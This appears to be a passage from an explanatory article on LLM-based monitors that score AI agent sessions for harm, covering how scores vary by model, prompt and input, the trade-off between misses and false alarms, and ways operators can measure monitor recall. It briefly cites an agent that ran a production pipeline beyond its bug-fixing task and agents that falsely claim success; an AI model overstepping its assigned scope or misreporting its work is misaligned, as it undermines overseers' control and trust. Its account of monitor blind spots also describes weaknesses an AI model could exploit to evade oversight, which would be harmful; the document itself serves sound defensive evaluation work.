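Models can score the same session differently, so a threshold such as "7 out of 10" can flag different sessions depending on the model. Apollo Research gave 16 models the same scoring instructions and sessions. In one session, an agent that was supposed only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline. The reference severity was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 scored it 5 and GPT-5.5 scored it 7. Of these three, only GPT-5.5 would have raised an alarm at a threshold of 7. GPT-5.5 also gave a 7 to a harmless website token with a reference severity of 2, so switching to it could raise more false alarms as well as catch more real problems.

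Editing the prompt can have a similar but smaller effect. In Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), removing the description of each severity level raised the average scoring error by 0.08 points on the ten-point scale. The ranking of sessions stayed almost the same, so a developer who checked only the ranking would miss the shift.

The monitor's input can matter more. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements. They kept each recommendation and the text of its reviews the same, but varied the work trace (an account of the steps the recommending model claimed to have taken) and whether each review was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described.

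When the reviews had no labels, adding a detailed trace cut the miss rate from 1.4% to 0% and raised the false positive rate from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations, the trace is worthwhile only if

0.014 × cost of a miss > 0.21 × cost of a false alarm

A miss must therefore be at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. When a share b of the recommendations are flawed, the minimum ratio is 15 × (1 − b) ÷ b. If 1 in 100 is flawed, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as harmful.

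The ratio of 15 is sensitive to small changes in the number of misses. Each condition had about 285 flawed recommendations, so a miss rate of 1.4% is only 4 misses. With 2 misses the ratio would have been 30, and with 6 it would have been 10. Misses were rare because the evidence of each error was always visible, which often isn't true of errors in an agent's actions.

The increase in false alarms is better supported, but it came mainly from three open-weight models. The worst model's false alarm rate rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the most elaborate trace, while the rates for two Claude models rose by 8 and 11 points. Labelling each review with its restaurant lowered the worst model's rate from 96% to 65%. An operator whose monitor raises too many false alarms may therefore get better results by making the monitor's evidence clearer than by raising its threshold.

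### What an operator can track

An operator can watch for these changes with records that the monitor already produces and a modest amount of extra testing.

| What to track | Which error it reveals |
| :- | :- |
| Denials per session | Mostly false alarms, if the number rises suddenly |
| Overrides, where a user allows what the monitor blocked | False alarms |
| Random samples of allowed actions | Misses |
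| Planted harmful test cases | Misses of known kinds |

Denials per session are the easiest to count but the hardest to interpret. If the average doubles after an update, either the monitor has become stricter or the agent is attempting more harmful actions, and someone has to read a sample of the denials to find out which. A sudden fall also needs checking, since the Mistral update that halved recall would have looked like an improvement. Counting denials by tool makes the cause easier to find.

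Overrides suggest which alarms were false, though they overstate the number if users approve actions carelessly. When a user stops the agent or undoes an action the monitor allowed, the monitor may have missed a problem.

Operators can find unnoticed misses only by reviewing allowed actions, but a purely random sample has to be huge. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor misses 17% of those, about 1 allowed action in 5,900 is a miss. A reviewer would need to check about 17,500 allowed actions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling heavily from actions that scored just below the threshold and lightly from the rest is more efficient. To estimate the overall miss rate from such a sample, the operator weights each miss by the inverse of its probability of being sampled.

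A second model can read far more than a person can. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes using automated judges on 8,600 real transcripts to track, among other things, how often agents falsely claim success. The second model should preferably come from a different developer than the monitor. Apollo Research found that Claude models tended to make the same scoring errors as each other, with correlations of up to 0.78, and that two GPT models were almost as similar. A judge from the same family as the monitor may therefore miss the same actions.

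An operator can measure recall directly with planted test cases, because they are known to be harmful. The operator can submit them to a copy of the monitor without running anything dangerous. With 200 cases, a measured recall of 83% has a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 88%. Running the same cases before and after a change also shows which ones the monitor has started to miss. If some cases are kept from the people who tune the monitor, the operator can use them to check whether it has been overfitted to the others.

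Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) proposes new rounds of attacks when a developer releases a new version of a monitor or when the models it watches become riskier. Planted cases take little enough work that developers can run them more often, including whenever the agent gets a new tool or the monitor's prompt changes. Developers should run the monitor on a stored set of harmless cases at the same time, because a monitor that catches more of the planted harms may just be blocking more of everything.
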